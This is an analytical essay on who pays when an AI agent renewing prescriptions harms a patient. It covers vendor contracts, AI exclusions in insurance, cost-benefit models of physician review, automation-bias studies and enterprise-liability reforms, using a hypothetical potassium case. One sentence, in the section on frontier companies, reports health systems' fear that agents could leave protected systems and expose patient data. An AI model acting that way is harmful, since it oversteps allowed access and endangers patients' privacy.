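Healio (2024) quoted advice that medical practices "push back hard" and make the AI company pay for errors in its output, because the company will probably write the contract. Morgan Lewis' *Terms and Conditions May Apply* (2026) also recommends strong indemnities. ArentFox Schiff's *AI Service Agreements in Health Care* notes that vendors may resist broad indemnities, especially when they use customers' data to improve models for other clients.

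Stanford HAI suggests a compromise in which developers pay for errors in the model's output and hospitals pay for errors from poor deployment or misuse. This works when the output contains a made-up test result, or when a hospital uses an adult product on children. It does not settle who pays in the potassium case, where the output was wrong because nobody had connected a laboratory to the system. The contract should specify who must make sure that outside results arrive, and who pays if they don't.

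#### The standoff with the frontier companies

In 2024 Stanford HAI described a buyer's market, in which AI developers competed for hospitals' business and data. The lawyers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed also thought hospitals had economic power over developers. In October 2026, however, Brian Anderson of the Coalition for Health AI described a standoff that suggests hospitals have less power over the companies that build the most advanced models. He told Tanner that health systems were deeply concerned about using agents for high-risk tasks, and feared that agents could leave protected systems and expose patients' data.

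The hospitals' best argument is that they cannot inspect or retrain the model. The model companies can answer that they sell one model for thousands of uses and do not choose the drugs or the laboratory connections. In the potassium case, that answer is convincing from the company that made the base model, but not from the firm that built the renewal agent. If the model had failed to follow a clear instruction to require a recent test, the hospitals would have the better argument. A single clause that puts every loss on one side will therefore be wrong in many cases, and it will also affect how much care each side takes.

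### Insurance in 2026

The division in the table assumes that everyone can pay, which often depends on insurance. For years, insurers covered losses from AI under ordinary policies because the policies did not mention it. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, compares this "silent AI" cover with earlier cover for hacking. Some twenty years ago, insurers found they had been providing that cover and responded with exclusions and separate cyber policies. Lyons sees the same thing happening faster with AI.

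#### Malpractice policies

Covington's *AI Brings New Insurance Concerns for Healthcare Providers* (2023) reported that insurers had not yet revised malpractice policies for AI, and that existing policies might still pay when an AI risk resembled a human one. A physician's careless approval of a renewal fits that description. Coverage is more doubtful for a renewal that no clinician saw, because these policies usually cover professional services by the insured, and the insurer could argue that software provided the service. The hospital would reply that the claim concerns its own failure to supervise.

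By October 2025 some malpractice insurers were adding AI riders (policy amendments) or selling specialised cover. Deepika Srivastava of The Doctors Company, a malpractice insurer, said in Medical Economics' *AI on Trial* (2025) that insurers were aiming these particularly at practices that relied very heavily on AI. Mansi and colleagues recommend checking that a malpractice policy covers both the technology and doctors' use of it. A hospital using an agent should also ask whether the policy covers actions that no clinician approved.

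#### Exclusions in general policies

General liability insurance, which businesses buy to cover injuries to the public, has changed more sharply. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard forms for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. According to Lyons, form CG 40 47 excludes injury "arising out of" generative AI, which it defines broadly as a machine-learning system that can create content or responses.

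An AI exclusion is likely to affect a vendor more than a hospital, whose general policy often excludes professional services already. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) describes a related form, CG 35 08, that removes bodily injury cover from products and completed work insurance, which a vendor would normally use when its product hurts someone.

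Vendors also buy errors and omissions insurance, which covers mistakes in professional work. The insurer Berkley has introduced an "absolute" AI exclusion for this and two other kinds of policy. *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies* (Dubose and Van Houten, 2026) quotes another exclusion that applies to any claim "in any way involving" the insured's actual or alleged use of generative AI.

If the potassium vendor's policy had such wording, the vendor might argue that the injury came from ordinary software faults, namely a missing laboratory connection and a missing rule. The insurer would answer that a generative model had sent the renewal. When Insurance Journal reported on these exclusions in July, no leading case had settled how courts would read them. If the insurer won and the vendor had no money of its own, the patient in the capped example would receive $770,000 instead of $1.22 million.

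Nobody knows how many policies contain the exclusions. In July, the form's co-author could not say how many insurers were adopting them, but *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reported in November that they were spreading through both general liability and errors and omissions policies. John Doyle, the head of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty", as *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reported in October. A lawyer interviewed by Insurance Journal said some insurers may instead charge extra for the risk.

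Insurers have good reason to hesitate. Lyons points out that they have few past losses on which to base prices, and that AI can turn one error into thousands of identical claims. A renewal agent with a bad rule, for example, could repeat the same error for many patients.

#### Cover for an AI system

Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) reports that Doctronic's malpractice policy explicitly covers its AI system. Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told IT Brief UK that if patients have problems, "whether it's caused by the AI or not - we will take the risk". His statement is broader than the company's terms, which cap what it owes at its insurance limits.

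Many physicians' policies pay up to $1 million per claim and $3 million a year. If an AI company had the same limits and one bad rule injured five patients as badly as the potassium patient, their losses would total $7.5 million. The policy would pay at most $3 million, or $600,000 each, which would cover only each patient's economic loss. The company could not easily make up the difference from its revenue. At the $4 Doctronic charged per renewal in January, a company would need 375,000 renewals to bring in the $1.5 million for one such injury.

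## How the allocation of liability changes oversight

How insurers, hospitals and vendors divide a loss affects how much each will spend to prevent the next one. Economists have modelled this effect since the early 1970s, usually assuming that a party takes a precaution only if it saves that party more than it costs.

### The Hand formula and a $5 check

Judge Hand expressed his test for negligence as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. Omitting a precaution is negligent if the burden of taking it, B, is less than the expected loss, P × L, where L is the loss from an accident. Few precautions prevent every accident, so P has to be the amount by which the precaution reduces the probability of an accident.

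Suppose a renewal agent makes a serious error once in 5,000 renewals, and each error causes an average loss of $150,000. The expected loss is $30 per renewal. A physician who spends two minutes checking a renewal costs the hospital $5 and catches 60 percent of the errors, so each check reduces the expected loss by $18. Because a check costs less than the loss it prevents, a hospital that skipped the checks would be negligent under Hand's formula.

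The hospital, however, will compare the $5 cost of a check with its own saving. If it bears only 20 percent of the losses, a check saves it $3.60, so skipping the check is cheaper. Its share could easily be that low if many injured patients never sue and other parties' insurers pay part of the rest. The hospital would need to bear about 28 percent of the losses for checking to pay for itself.

The value of a check also depends on the reviewer and on the agent:

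| Situation | Expected loss per renewal | Saved by a $5 check | Saved for a hospital that bears 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | $30 | $18 | $3.60 |
| Tired reviewers catch only 20% of errors | $30 | $6 | $1.20 |
| Errors fall to one in 50,000 | $3 | $1.80 | $0.36 |

When reviewers are tired, a check is barely worth its cost, and the hospital would pay for one only if it bore at least 83 percent of the losses. With the safer agent, checking every renewal costs more than it saves, and the hospital should check only some of them.

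A hospital may still want a physician to approve every renewal, even if this prevents no injuries, because approval could shift some of the hospital's liability to the physician. At a 20 percent share, the hospital expects to pay $6 per renewal for the agent's errors. If a one-second click moved half of that to an independent physician's insurer, the hospital would save $3 per renewal.

### Care, activity and strict liability

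Under a negligence rule, the hospital pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If courts applied Hand's formula perfectly and every injured patient sued, the hospital would check each renewal to avoid liability. Patients would bear the remaining $12 of expected loss from errors that the reviewers missed. Under strict liability, the hospital would bear that $12 instead, but it would still check each renewal because each $5 check would prevent $18 of expected loss.

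A hospital would use the agent more under negligence than under strict liability. Suppose a nurse would cost $10 more per renewal than the agent and make hardly any serious errors. Under negligence, the hospital gains $5 by switching to the agent, because it saves $10 and spends $5 on the check. But patients lose $12, so the switch does more harm than good. A strictly liable hospital would keep the nurse because it would have to pay that $12 if it switched.

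The Harvard economist Steven Shavell applied this distinction between care and activity to self-driving cars in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles* (2019). He assumes that every accident involves two fully autonomous cars and harms both travellers equally. Travellers choose how safe a car to buy and how many miles to ride, and they treat a risk as equal to its average cost. If each traveller loses $25,000 in a crash, the crash costs society $50,000. Travellers therefore choose the right amount of safety and mileage only if each expects to bear the full $50,000.

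Ordinary strict liability doesn't achieve this. Each traveller pays the other $25,000 and receives $25,000, so both end up where they would be with no liability. Making manufacturers strictly liable to the people in the other car has the same result, because the manufacturers pass the cost on to their customers as a charge per mile. A fault rule leads to safe cars, but people generally travel the wrong number of miles. Shavell proposes that each party pay damages to the state, so that each bears both its own loss and the other's.

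That solution does not apply to the potassium case, because neither the hospital nor the vendor is physically injured. Shavell accepts that when one side causes the harm and the other suffers nearly all of it, strict liability already gives the injurer reasonably good incentives, as long as careless victims lose their claims.

A court can enforce a standard of care only if it knows what the standard should be and can see whether the defendant met it. Shavell doubts that courts could decide whether a car's sensors should detect black ice, or how thoroughly a manufacturer should test a new material. Courts would make some standards too strict and others too lax, and would overlook some precautions entirely. A strictly liable company has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those a court would overlook. This part of the argument also applies well to AI agents. For a renewal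 agent, such precautions might include carefully choosing the order in which renewals appear on the physician's list, or retesting the agent soon after an update.

American product liability requires a defect, unlike Shavell's version of strict liability, so it brings back some of the difficulty of judging a complicated design.

Strict liability can also discourage useful software. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* warns that greater liability may lead developers and hospitals to keep beneficial algorithms out of care. The risk is serious when a hospital pays for all the harm an agent causes but receives nothing for the harm the agent prevents, such as harm to patients who would otherwise have run out of tablets.

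### Who can avoid the loss most cheaply

In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), Guido Calabresi proposed placing a loss on whoever could avoid it at the lowest cost, who is not necessarily the person nearest to the accident or the one who signed the form.

Suppose a health system handles 100,000 renewals a year and the agent makes 20 serious errors, ten of them because it cannot see outside laboratory results. Physicians could check every renewal for $500,000 a year, but they would catch none of those ten errors if they looked only at the agent's file. Connecting the agent to the outside laboratories might cost $200,000 and prevent most of them. The vendor might be able to add a hard stop for even less and supply it to all its customers. Under Calabresi's rule, the health system or the vendor should bear the loss from these errors, and the physician should be liable only for errors that a person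 can catch more cheaply than software can.

A contract can remove the vendor's incentive to add the hard stop. If the hospital has agreed to cover the vendor's losses from patients' claims, the vendor saves nothing by adding the stop, even though it may be the only party able to write one. The hospital could demand the stop as a condition of buying the agent, but only if it knew about the problem when it signed.

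### A model of doctors who agree with the AI

Liability can also distort the doctor's check on the AI. *Explainability matters* (Wei, Verona and colleagues, 2025) models a doctor whose only aim is to minimise liability when using diagnostic AI. It compares an "Oracle", which gives no reasons, with an "AI Colleague", which explains its conclusions as well as a doctor would.

With the Oracle, the doctor is not liable for a correct decision. A doctor who rejects correct advice bears the whole loss, L. A doctor who accepts wrong advice bears only a part, S, because the maker may share the blame or take all of it. If the AI is right with probability p, the expected liability is:

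- (1 − p) × S for accepting the advice
- p × L for rejecting it

Accepting the advice is legally safer for the doctor when p is greater than S / (S + L). A doctor who expects half the blame for a shared mistake should therefore accept the advice of any system that is right more than a third of the time, and even a doctor who expects all the blame should accept it if the system is right more than half the time. Regulators are unlikely to certify a less accurate system than that, so the safest legal strategy is to agree every time. Wei and colleagues call this a new form of defensive medicine because it protects the doctor and not the patient.

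With the AI Colleague, the doctor bears the whole loss for either kind of mistake and can choose between always agreeing and assessing each answer. The model gives the doctor a level of diligence, k, and the system a level of explainability, E, both with a maximum of 1. The doctor spots a wrong answer with probability k × p × E and wrongly rejects a correct one with probability (1 − k) × (1 − pE). Independent assessment is the safer choice when k is greater than:

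(1 − pE) / [(1 − p)E + 1 − pE]

With a perfect explanation, this threshold is 0.5, so a moderately diligent doctor does better by thinking independently. If the system is right 70 percent of the time and E is only 0.5, the threshold rises to 0.81.

The Oracle result plausibly explains why doctors might approve everything, and it fits mock jurors' tendency to penalise doctors who reject correct advice. The AI Colleague result depends more on assumptions. The model leaves out the time an assessment takes, which accounts for the entire $5 in the renewal example. It also treats rejecting a correct answer as a full-scale injury, but wrongly holding a renewal usually leads only to a phone call or an extra blood test.

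The most doubtful assumption is that better explanations help doctors spot errors. The 2026 review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that explanations do not consistently reduce overreliance on AI and sometimes increase trust in wrong answers. It also reports that people defer more as an answer becomes harder to verify. For a prescription renewal, the date of the last potassium test would therefore probably help a reviewer more than a paragraph of the agent's reasoning.

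### What clinicians do when the AI is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The largest effect comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) summarises. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. These are the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

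| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the experts lost almost half their accuracy. The figures may not apply in practice, because the AI was simulated and made errors far more often than a renewal agent would. Rarer errors could make the bias worse, since a reviewer who has seen a thousand correct renewals has little reason to suspect the next one.

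A trial with pharmacists is closer to prescription renewals. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025), in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, asked 30 pharmacists to check photographs of filled bottles against the correct drug. Each checked 100 bottles alone and 100 with AI advice. Half of the pharmacists also saw how certain the AI was.

Without AI, the pharmacists caught 81.2 percent of the wrong drugs. When the AI mistakenly approved a wrong drug, they caught 76.7 percent if it gave no measure of certainty and 83.3 percent if it did. This difference is only weak evidence for showing certainty. Each pharmacist saw two such bottles, so each of the last two figures comes from 30 decisions, and the groups differ by two decisions.

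The trial provides better evidence about false alarms, because each pharmacist saw 16 of them. Pharmacists working alone accepted 94.6 percent of correctly filled bottles. When the AI wrongly advised rejecting a bottle, they accepted it only 81.2 percent of the time without the certainty display and 86.2 percent with it. AI advice still raised their overall accuracy, from 91.3 percent to 94.2 percent without the display and 93.1 percent with it. A hospital could therefore see better average results while its reviewers became worse at catching the agent's mistakes.

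Warnings about particular cases may help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, gave 72 physicians six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained serious planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each answer, which the researchers derived from three other AI models. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the others, although the true effect could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points. The method would probably not have helped the potassium patient if all the models had read the same incomplete record.

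Physicians in practice may be less suggestible than these experiments imply. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (2026), a trial with real patients, compared notes written by physicians with and without a chatbot's help. Statistical software could barely distinguish the two sets of notes, so the physicians were apparently not copying the chatbot's assessments. But the comparison did not isolate the cases in which the chatbot was wrong, the ones that matter for automation bias.

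None of these studies tested a physician supervising an agent that had already acted. *Agentic AI in medicine* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 557 studies of medical agents and found that most used benchmarks, simulations or old records, and that researchers assessed clinicians' oversight less consistently than accuracy.

### Whether the threat of a lawsuit improves care

The economic models predict that people who bear more of a loss will take more care. Malpractice law offers decades of evidence on this, and most of it is discouraging. Mello, Frakes and colleagues (2020), in *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality*, reviewed 37 studies that compared the risk of malpractice liability with the quality of care. Some studies covered more than one kind of outcome:

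| Outcome | Studies | No link with liability risk | Some evidence of a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstetric outcomes, such as birth injuries | 16 | 9 | 7 |
| Deaths outside obstetrics | 20 | 15 | 5 |
| Readmissions and avoidable admissions | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Other measures, such as patient satisfaction | 12 | 7 | 5 |

Liability seems to change how much care doctors provide. Active-duty members of the US military cannot sue over treatment by military doctors on a base, but they can sue if a civilian hospital treats them. Their families can sue in either place. In *Defensive Medicine*, Frakes and Gruber (2019) used these differences, and the closure of some base hospitals, to estimate how care changes when patients cannot sue. Inpatient spending was about 5 percent lower, with no measurable harm to patients. Diagnostic testing was 22 percent lower, according to NBER's *Medical Spending Is Higher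 When Doctors Can Be Sued* (2018).

This is good evidence that some tests protect doctors more than patients. The effect is less certain to occur elsewhere, because military doctors are more likely to be on a salary and active-duty patients are healthier than most. A blood test for someone taking spironolactone is also very different from a typical defensive test, since it checks for a known danger of the drug.

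The newest review, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026), is more favourable to limits on liability. It concludes that caps on non-economic damages reduce many services without generally harming patients, although the results for diagnostic tests are mixed. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members benefit from such caps, funded the work. The review does include contrary findings, including a study in which non-fatal safety incidents rose after states adopted caps.

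Some states have limited joint and several liability, so that a defendant with a small share of the fault no longer has to cover the other defendants' shares. Courtemanche and Garuccio count six findings of better obstetric quality after this change, three of no effect and none of harm. This may be because doctors take more care when a wealthier hospital is less likely to pay for their mistakes.

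The content of the legal standard may affect the quality of care more than the size of the award does. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, found signs that quality improved when states began to hold doctors to higher clinical standards, but no sign that it fell when states capped damages. A clear rule against renewing spironolactone without a recent potassium test might therefore do more good than a larger verdict after an injury.

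Liability probably has so little effect on individual doctors because insurance pays most of their losses and their fear of lawsuits has little to do with the actual risk. A separate review, also called *Defensive Medicine*, reports that 68 percent of physicians in the five states with the highest malpractice risk said they practised defensively, compared with 64 percent in the five lowest. Hospitals may respond more rationally, since many large health systems insure themselves and a hospital can change a process for every patient at once. But the evidence about doctors does not show that hospitals would.

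### Which renewals need sign-off

A hospital should use software hard stops to prevent the errors they can, and save its reviewers for questions that need judgment, such as what to do when a patient's kidneys are getting worse.

For the remaining risks, the choice between sign-off and later review depends on how quickly the harm develops. Suppose waiting for sign-off costs patients an average of $2 per renewal, because some run out of tablets. Using the original figures, a $5 check before the renewal then has a net benefit of $11. A check that evening costs the same and avoids the delay. If it could prevent 95 percent of the harm, as it might for a slow rise in potassium, its net benefit would be $12.10. If it could prevent only 10 percent, as with a severe allergy to the first tablet, it would cost $3.20 more than it saved. The hospital should require sign-off where harm develops quickly,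 and could let the agent act first where harm develops slowly, if someone really does read the list that evening.

### How many renewals one person can check

At two minutes each, a physician can check 30 renewals an hour, but may lose focus before the working day ends. Suppose a reviewer catches 60 percent of errors in the first 60 renewals and 20 percent in the next 60. The 120 checks save $1,440 in expected loss. Two reviewers who each checked 60 would save $2,160 for the same total pay. The hospital should therefore limit each reviewer to the number of renewals they can check before their catch rate starts to fall.

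No good study gives that limit for AI renewals, so each hospital would have to measure it. Real errors are too rare to use for this, because at one error in 5,000, a reviewer who checks 60 renewals a day would encounter one about every 83 working days. The hospital can instead plant errors in the list, as the experimenters did, and make sure none can reach a pharmacy. Fifty planted errors would be enough to distinguish a reviewer who catches 60 percent from one who catches 20 percent.

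Reviewing can also take more effort than the time spent on it suggests. AI drafts of messages to patients saved clinicians about 20 seconds each, according to NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times*, but the effort of reviewing them may have offset the gain. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that drafts adapted to each physician's way of writing were 33 percent more accurate and needed 26 percent less editing. A vendor can therefore make review easier as well as less necessary, but it has little reason to do so if the hospital pays for the reviewers and for the errors they miss.

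### When to check only a sample

If errors fall to one in 50,000, checking all 100,000 renewals a year costs $500,000 and saves $180,000. But the errors are unlikely to be spread evenly. Suppose a tenth of the renewals, for drugs such as spironolactone and blood thinners, account for nine-tenths of the errors. Checking only those 10,000 costs $50,000 and saves $162,000, so the hospital should keep checking all 10,000 and sample the rest.

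The purpose of reviewing a random sample of the safer renewals is to show whether the agent has changed. Reviewers should count common warning signs, such as out-of-date tests or unanswered questions, because at these rates a 5 percent sample would contain a serious error only about once a century. If 2 percent of renewals normally rely on an out-of-date test, the sample would contain about 90 such renewals a year, and the hospital could notice within a few months if an update doubled the rate.

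### Telling review from approval

How often a reviewer overrules the agent is a poor measure of real review, because a low rate could mean that the agent is excellent or that nobody is reading. The share of deliberately planted errors that the reviewer catches is much better evidence, because it measures the error detection that the $5 is supposed to pay for.

Reviewers also need information that the agent lacked, because the agent's file can look normal when a newer result is missing from it. Logging whether reviewers open outside records or contact patients would show whether they can catch such errors.

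Oversight also depends on when the physician sees the agent's proposal. Wei and colleagues cite radiology research that found people judge most independently when the AI gives its opinion second. For high-risk drugs, the screen could show the patient's record and withhold the agent's proposal until the physician has made a choice. This would take longer, so a hospital that bears little of the loss is unlikely to adopt it. Such a hospital also has a reason not to measure how often its reviewers catch the agent's errors, because a patient's lawyer could use a bad result against it.

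## Judging enterprise liability and the other reform proposals

Enterprise liability makes one organisation, instead of individuals, liable for all injuries in a course of care. Lawyers proposed it for medicine long before hospitals used AI. Under a strict form, a hospital would have to pay for an agent's errors whether or not anyone was careless. It would then have less reason to avoid measuring its reviewers' performance, because poor results could no longer lose it the case.

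### Why enterprise liability failed in the 1990s

Reformers took much of their evidence from the Harvard Medical Practice Study, whose reviewers read about 30,000 records of patients treated in New York hospitals in 1984. The reviewers estimated that treatment had injured 3.7 percent of patients and that negligence had caused 27.6 percent of those injuries. Fewer than 2 percent of the negligent injuries led to a malpractice claim.

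Paul Weiler, a Harvard law professor, worked on that study. He and Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia also contributed to a 1991 study for the American Law Institute, which proposed making hospitals liable for malpractice by the doctors on their medical staff. In 1993 President Clinton's health reform task force considered a similar rule, but with liability falling on the health plans that would have organised most Americans' care. The AMA and doctor-owned malpractice insurers opposed it. The bill Clinton sent to Congress proposed only to test enterprise liability in some states, and the reform collapsed in September 1994.

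Abraham and Weiler published their full argument that December in *Enterprise Medical Liability and the Evolution of the American Health Care System*. They preferred to hold the hospital liable rather than the health plan, because a hospital chooses the equipment, hires the staff and can restrict or end a doctor's privileges. With a single defendant, the parties would also spend less on lawyers and experts arguing over which of several people was at fault. The patient would still have to prove negligence.

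No state adopted the proposal as a general rule. Many doctors were independent and worked at several hospitals, and they did not want any of those hospitals supervising them more closely. Hospitals and health plans had little reason to volunteer to take on other people's liability. The rule was also a poor fit for care in private offices unconnected to a hospital.

Some of these objections have weakened, since only about 42 percent of US physicians were in private practice in 2024, by the AMA's own count. Parts of the idea are already in use. A veteran injured by a doctor employed at a Veterans Affairs hospital sues the United States instead of the doctor, and in England the NHS pays for the negligence of its employed doctors.

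### The hospital alone, or everyone together

Legal scholars have revived the idea for AI in two versions. In one, the hospital is the enterprise. *Locating Liability for Medical AI* (Price and Cohen, 2023) proposes making hospitals broadly liable for negligent injuries within their systems, partly because a medical AI system can perform very differently from one place to another, so somebody has to adapt and monitor it locally. A hospital can do that only if it has the necessary information, so Price and Cohen would shift the liability to the developer if the developer keeps that information secret.

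The other version, common enterprise liability, treats the hospital, the developer and the clinician as a single entity. David Vladeck set out the theory for driverless cars in *Machines Without Principals* (2014). Consumer law already lets courts treat closely connected companies as one enterprise and hold each liable for the whole loss. Vladeck combined this with strict liability, which he called a "court-compelled insurance regime", for accidents that nobody can trace to a particular company's mistake.

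Schweikart (2021) lists common enterprise liability among the ways tort law might respond to medical AI, and Sundholm (2025), in *Frontiers of Medtech*, considers it for systems that are opaque and keep changing. Glenn Cohen told Medical Brief that defendants may blame one another and may already have reallocated the liability by contract. Common enterprise liability addresses this difficulty directly. Under Vladeck's theory, the patient needs to show only that the enterprise's activity injured her, whereas ordinary joint and several liability requires her to show first that each defendant is liable.

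### The potassium case under each version

Suppose again that the potassium patient's damages are $1.5 million, and that a jury would put 20 percent of the fault on the clinician, 50 percent on the hospital and 30 percent on the developer.

Under Price and Cohen's rule, the hospital would pay the whole $1.5 million if the patient proved that somebody in its system was negligent and that this caused her cardiac arrest. She could point to the decision to let the agent renew spironolactone on an old potassium result, regardless of whether a doctor, a manager or an analyst made it.

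The developer would pay instead if it had hidden the agent's inability to see outside laboratory results. The case is harder if the hospital never asked about such limits. A court should treat information as available if the developer would have supplied it on request, because otherwise hospitals would gain by not asking. The patient would still lose if every person involved had been careful, unless the court judged the agent's conduct as it would a clinician's.

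Under a strict common enterprise rule, she would not have to prove negligence at all. She would have to prove that the renewal caused the arrest, and could then collect $1.5 million from any of the three. They would divide the loss afterwards:

| Party | Equal shares | Shares by fault |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | $500,000 | $300,000 |
| Hospital | $500,000 | $750,000 |
| Developer | $500,000 | $450,000 |

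Equal shares of liability are easy to calculate but harsh on the physician. Dividing liability by fault is fairer, but it brings back the argument over who did what. The patient still benefits, because she is paid before that argument starts.

A physician who never saw the renewal could also have to pay the full amount first, and might be unable to recover the rest if the developer was bankrupt. Supporters' argument that clinicians benefit from the AI too is a weak reason to include an employed physician who had no say in buying the agent. The rule would work better if the hospital took the clinician's place, leaving only two members of the enterprise.

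### Objections to making the enterprise pay

A small rural hospital cannot inspect a language model and could not easily survive a few $1.5 million awards, so it might refuse to use agents that would help its patients. Price and Cohen's exception for secret information partly addresses this problem. The hospital can also buy insurance, and it does not need to understand a model to find out which laboratories' results the agent can read. But if the developer's contract limits its liability to a year's fees, the hospital may not be able to pass the cost of an award back to the developer, which would then have too little reason to fix the design.

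Some agents operate without a hospital. Doctronic, for example, deals with patients directly, so a rule that covers only hospitals would not apply to it. The liable enterprise should be whichever organisation has taken on the patient's care, which for Doctronic's prescription renewals is the company itself.

Sie's *Medical AI, Civil Recourse Theory, and No-Fault Compensation* makes the more theoretical objection that strict enterprise liability stretches tort principles beyond their proper limits. According to civil recourse theory, tort law exists to let people who have been wronged demand redress from the wrongdoer, so a court that makes a hospital pay when nobody did wrong is in effect running an insurance scheme.

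Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, has answered this kind of objection in his work on product liability. He argues that even when it is reasonable to carry on a risky activity, it can be wrong not to repair the harm done to the people it injures. His argument fits a hospital that saves money by replacing nurses with an agent, but it is less persuasive for the named physician, who may not have saved any money.

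Strict liability also makes causation more important. In the potassium case, a hospital that could not defend itself by proving it was careful would argue instead that heart failure caused the arrest. The patient would no longer have to show what competent clinicians do, but she would still have to show what stopped her heart.

### How the proposals compare

The other proposals differ from enterprise liability, and from each other, mainly in who pays and what the patient has to prove:

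| Proposal | Who pays | What the patient must prove | Who gains by taking care | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital enterprise liability | The hospital, or a developer that withheld information | Negligence in the hospital's system, and causation | Hospital | Hospitals pay for some faults they cannot fix |
| Strict common enterprise liability | Hospital, developer and clinician, each for the whole | Causation | All three, though each may wait for the others | Later disputes over shares |
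| Strict liability for developers | Developer | That the agent caused the injury | Developer | Higher prices and fewer products |
| Safe harbour for clinicians | The remaining defendants | A claim against someone else, or misuse by the clinician | Hospital and developer | Some patients lose an insured defendant |
| No-fault fund | Everyone who pays the levy | An injury that the fund covers | Depends on how the levy varies | More claims to pay |
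| Mandatory insurance | The same defendants, through insurers | The same as now | Depends on premiums | Premiums |
| Licensing the AI | Whoever the statute names | Depends on the statute | Whoever holds the licence | A public body to test and monitor agents |

Mandatory insurance can accompany any of the other proposals, and a licence could require it. A safe harbour, by contrast, removes a defendant without establishing who should pay instead.

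### Strict liability for developers

Existing product liability law requires a defect. A stricter rule, like the one Vladeck suggested for driverless cars, would make the developer pay for any injury its agent caused. The patient would not need to propose a safer design.

Developers do not control everything that makes an agent safe. In the potassium case, the hospital decided which laboratories to connect. If the developer pays regardless, the hospital can neglect those connections without paying for the harm that results.

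Developers could respond by refusing to activate an agent until the hospital has connected its laboratories, or by charging more where the records are poor. A company that supplies a single renewal agent can do this, but one that sells a general model for thousands of purposes cannot inspect every clinic, so strict liability makes more sense for the firm that built the agent.

### No-fault compensation funds

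A no-fault fund pays injured patients whether or not anyone was careless. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* cites three American precedents: the Florida and Virginia funds for babies with birth-related brain injuries and the federal program for vaccine injuries. Such programs usually raise money from a large group, decide claims by a simpler procedure and compensate more people than lawsuits do. Florida charges participating obstetricians $5,000 a year and hospitals $50 per birth. The vaccine program taxes each dose at 75 cents for each disease the vaccine prevents.

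New Zealand has gone much further. Its national accident scheme covers injuries from medical treatment, and patients who have cover cannot sue for compensatory damages. Since 2005, patients have been able to get cover without showing that anyone made a mistake.

A fund could leave the potassium patient better off even if it paid less than a successful lawsuit. Suppose it covered her $600,000 economic loss and paid her $250,000 for pain and suffering, the maximum under the vaccine program. She would receive $850,000. If she had a 40 percent chance of winning $1.5 million in court and her lawyer took a third of the award, she would receive $400,000 on average from suing, and any payment would take years.

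The fund would have many more claims to pay. In the Harvard study, treatment caused about 3.6 times as many injuries as negligence did. A fund for AI would also have to decide which injuries count as AI injuries. *Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* reports that technical disputes over what Florida's fund covers have led to duplicate lawsuits and have sometimes left hospitals liable for doctors' errors. A patient whose agent and doctor both made mistakes would face similar disputes.

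A flat levy also charges careful and careless companies the same amount. The fund could instead base the charge on each agent's record. If a serious error causes an average loss of $150,000, a company should pay $3 per renewal for an agent that makes one such error in 50,000 renewals, and $30 for an agent that makes one in 5,000. No company could afford to sell the second agent at the $4 that Doctronic charged in January. But the fund would need an accurate count of errors, and companies would have a strong reason to underreport them.

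*Artificial Intelligence and Liability in Medicine* suggests reserving special systems for algorithms that are both opaque (nobody can follow their reasoning) and plastic (they keep changing as they receive new data). A fixed scoring tool doesn't need one, because doctors and hospitals can check it. By that test, the potassium case belongs in an ordinary court, because the missing laboratory connection and the missing rule about old tests can be understood even though the model may be opaque.

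### Safe harbours for clinicians

A safe harbour protects a clinician who meets stated conditions from liability. Clinton's bill included a small trial of a safe harbour based on medical guidelines. Maine had already begun to let doctors in four specialties use approved guidelines as a defence, but they rarely did. Allen Kachalia and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 Oregon malpractice claims and judged that a similar rule would have changed the result in about 1 percent.

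The shield the AMA wants for AI would apply more often, because using a product as intended is an easier condition to meet. But the vendor largely decides its product's intended use. It could write instructions so broad that almost any approval would qualify, or so demanding that no busy doctor could follow them.

Legislators could avoid this by defining the physician's task in the statute. For example, a physician who signs off on a renewal might have to check the date of the last relevant test. Legislators should also ensure that another insured defendant takes the physician's place. Otherwise an injured patient of a small clinic might have only a claim against a bankrupt software company.

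### Mandatory insurance

Compulsory insurance would make it more likely that a defendant who loses can pay, which matters more as insurers add AI exclusions to ordinary policies. The patient would still have to prove the same things. In 1996 the lawyer Curtis Karnow proposed a registry that would certify software agents, charge premiums based on their risk, and pay for the harm they caused without determining who was at fault. In 2017 the European Parliament called for compulsory insurance for some robots.

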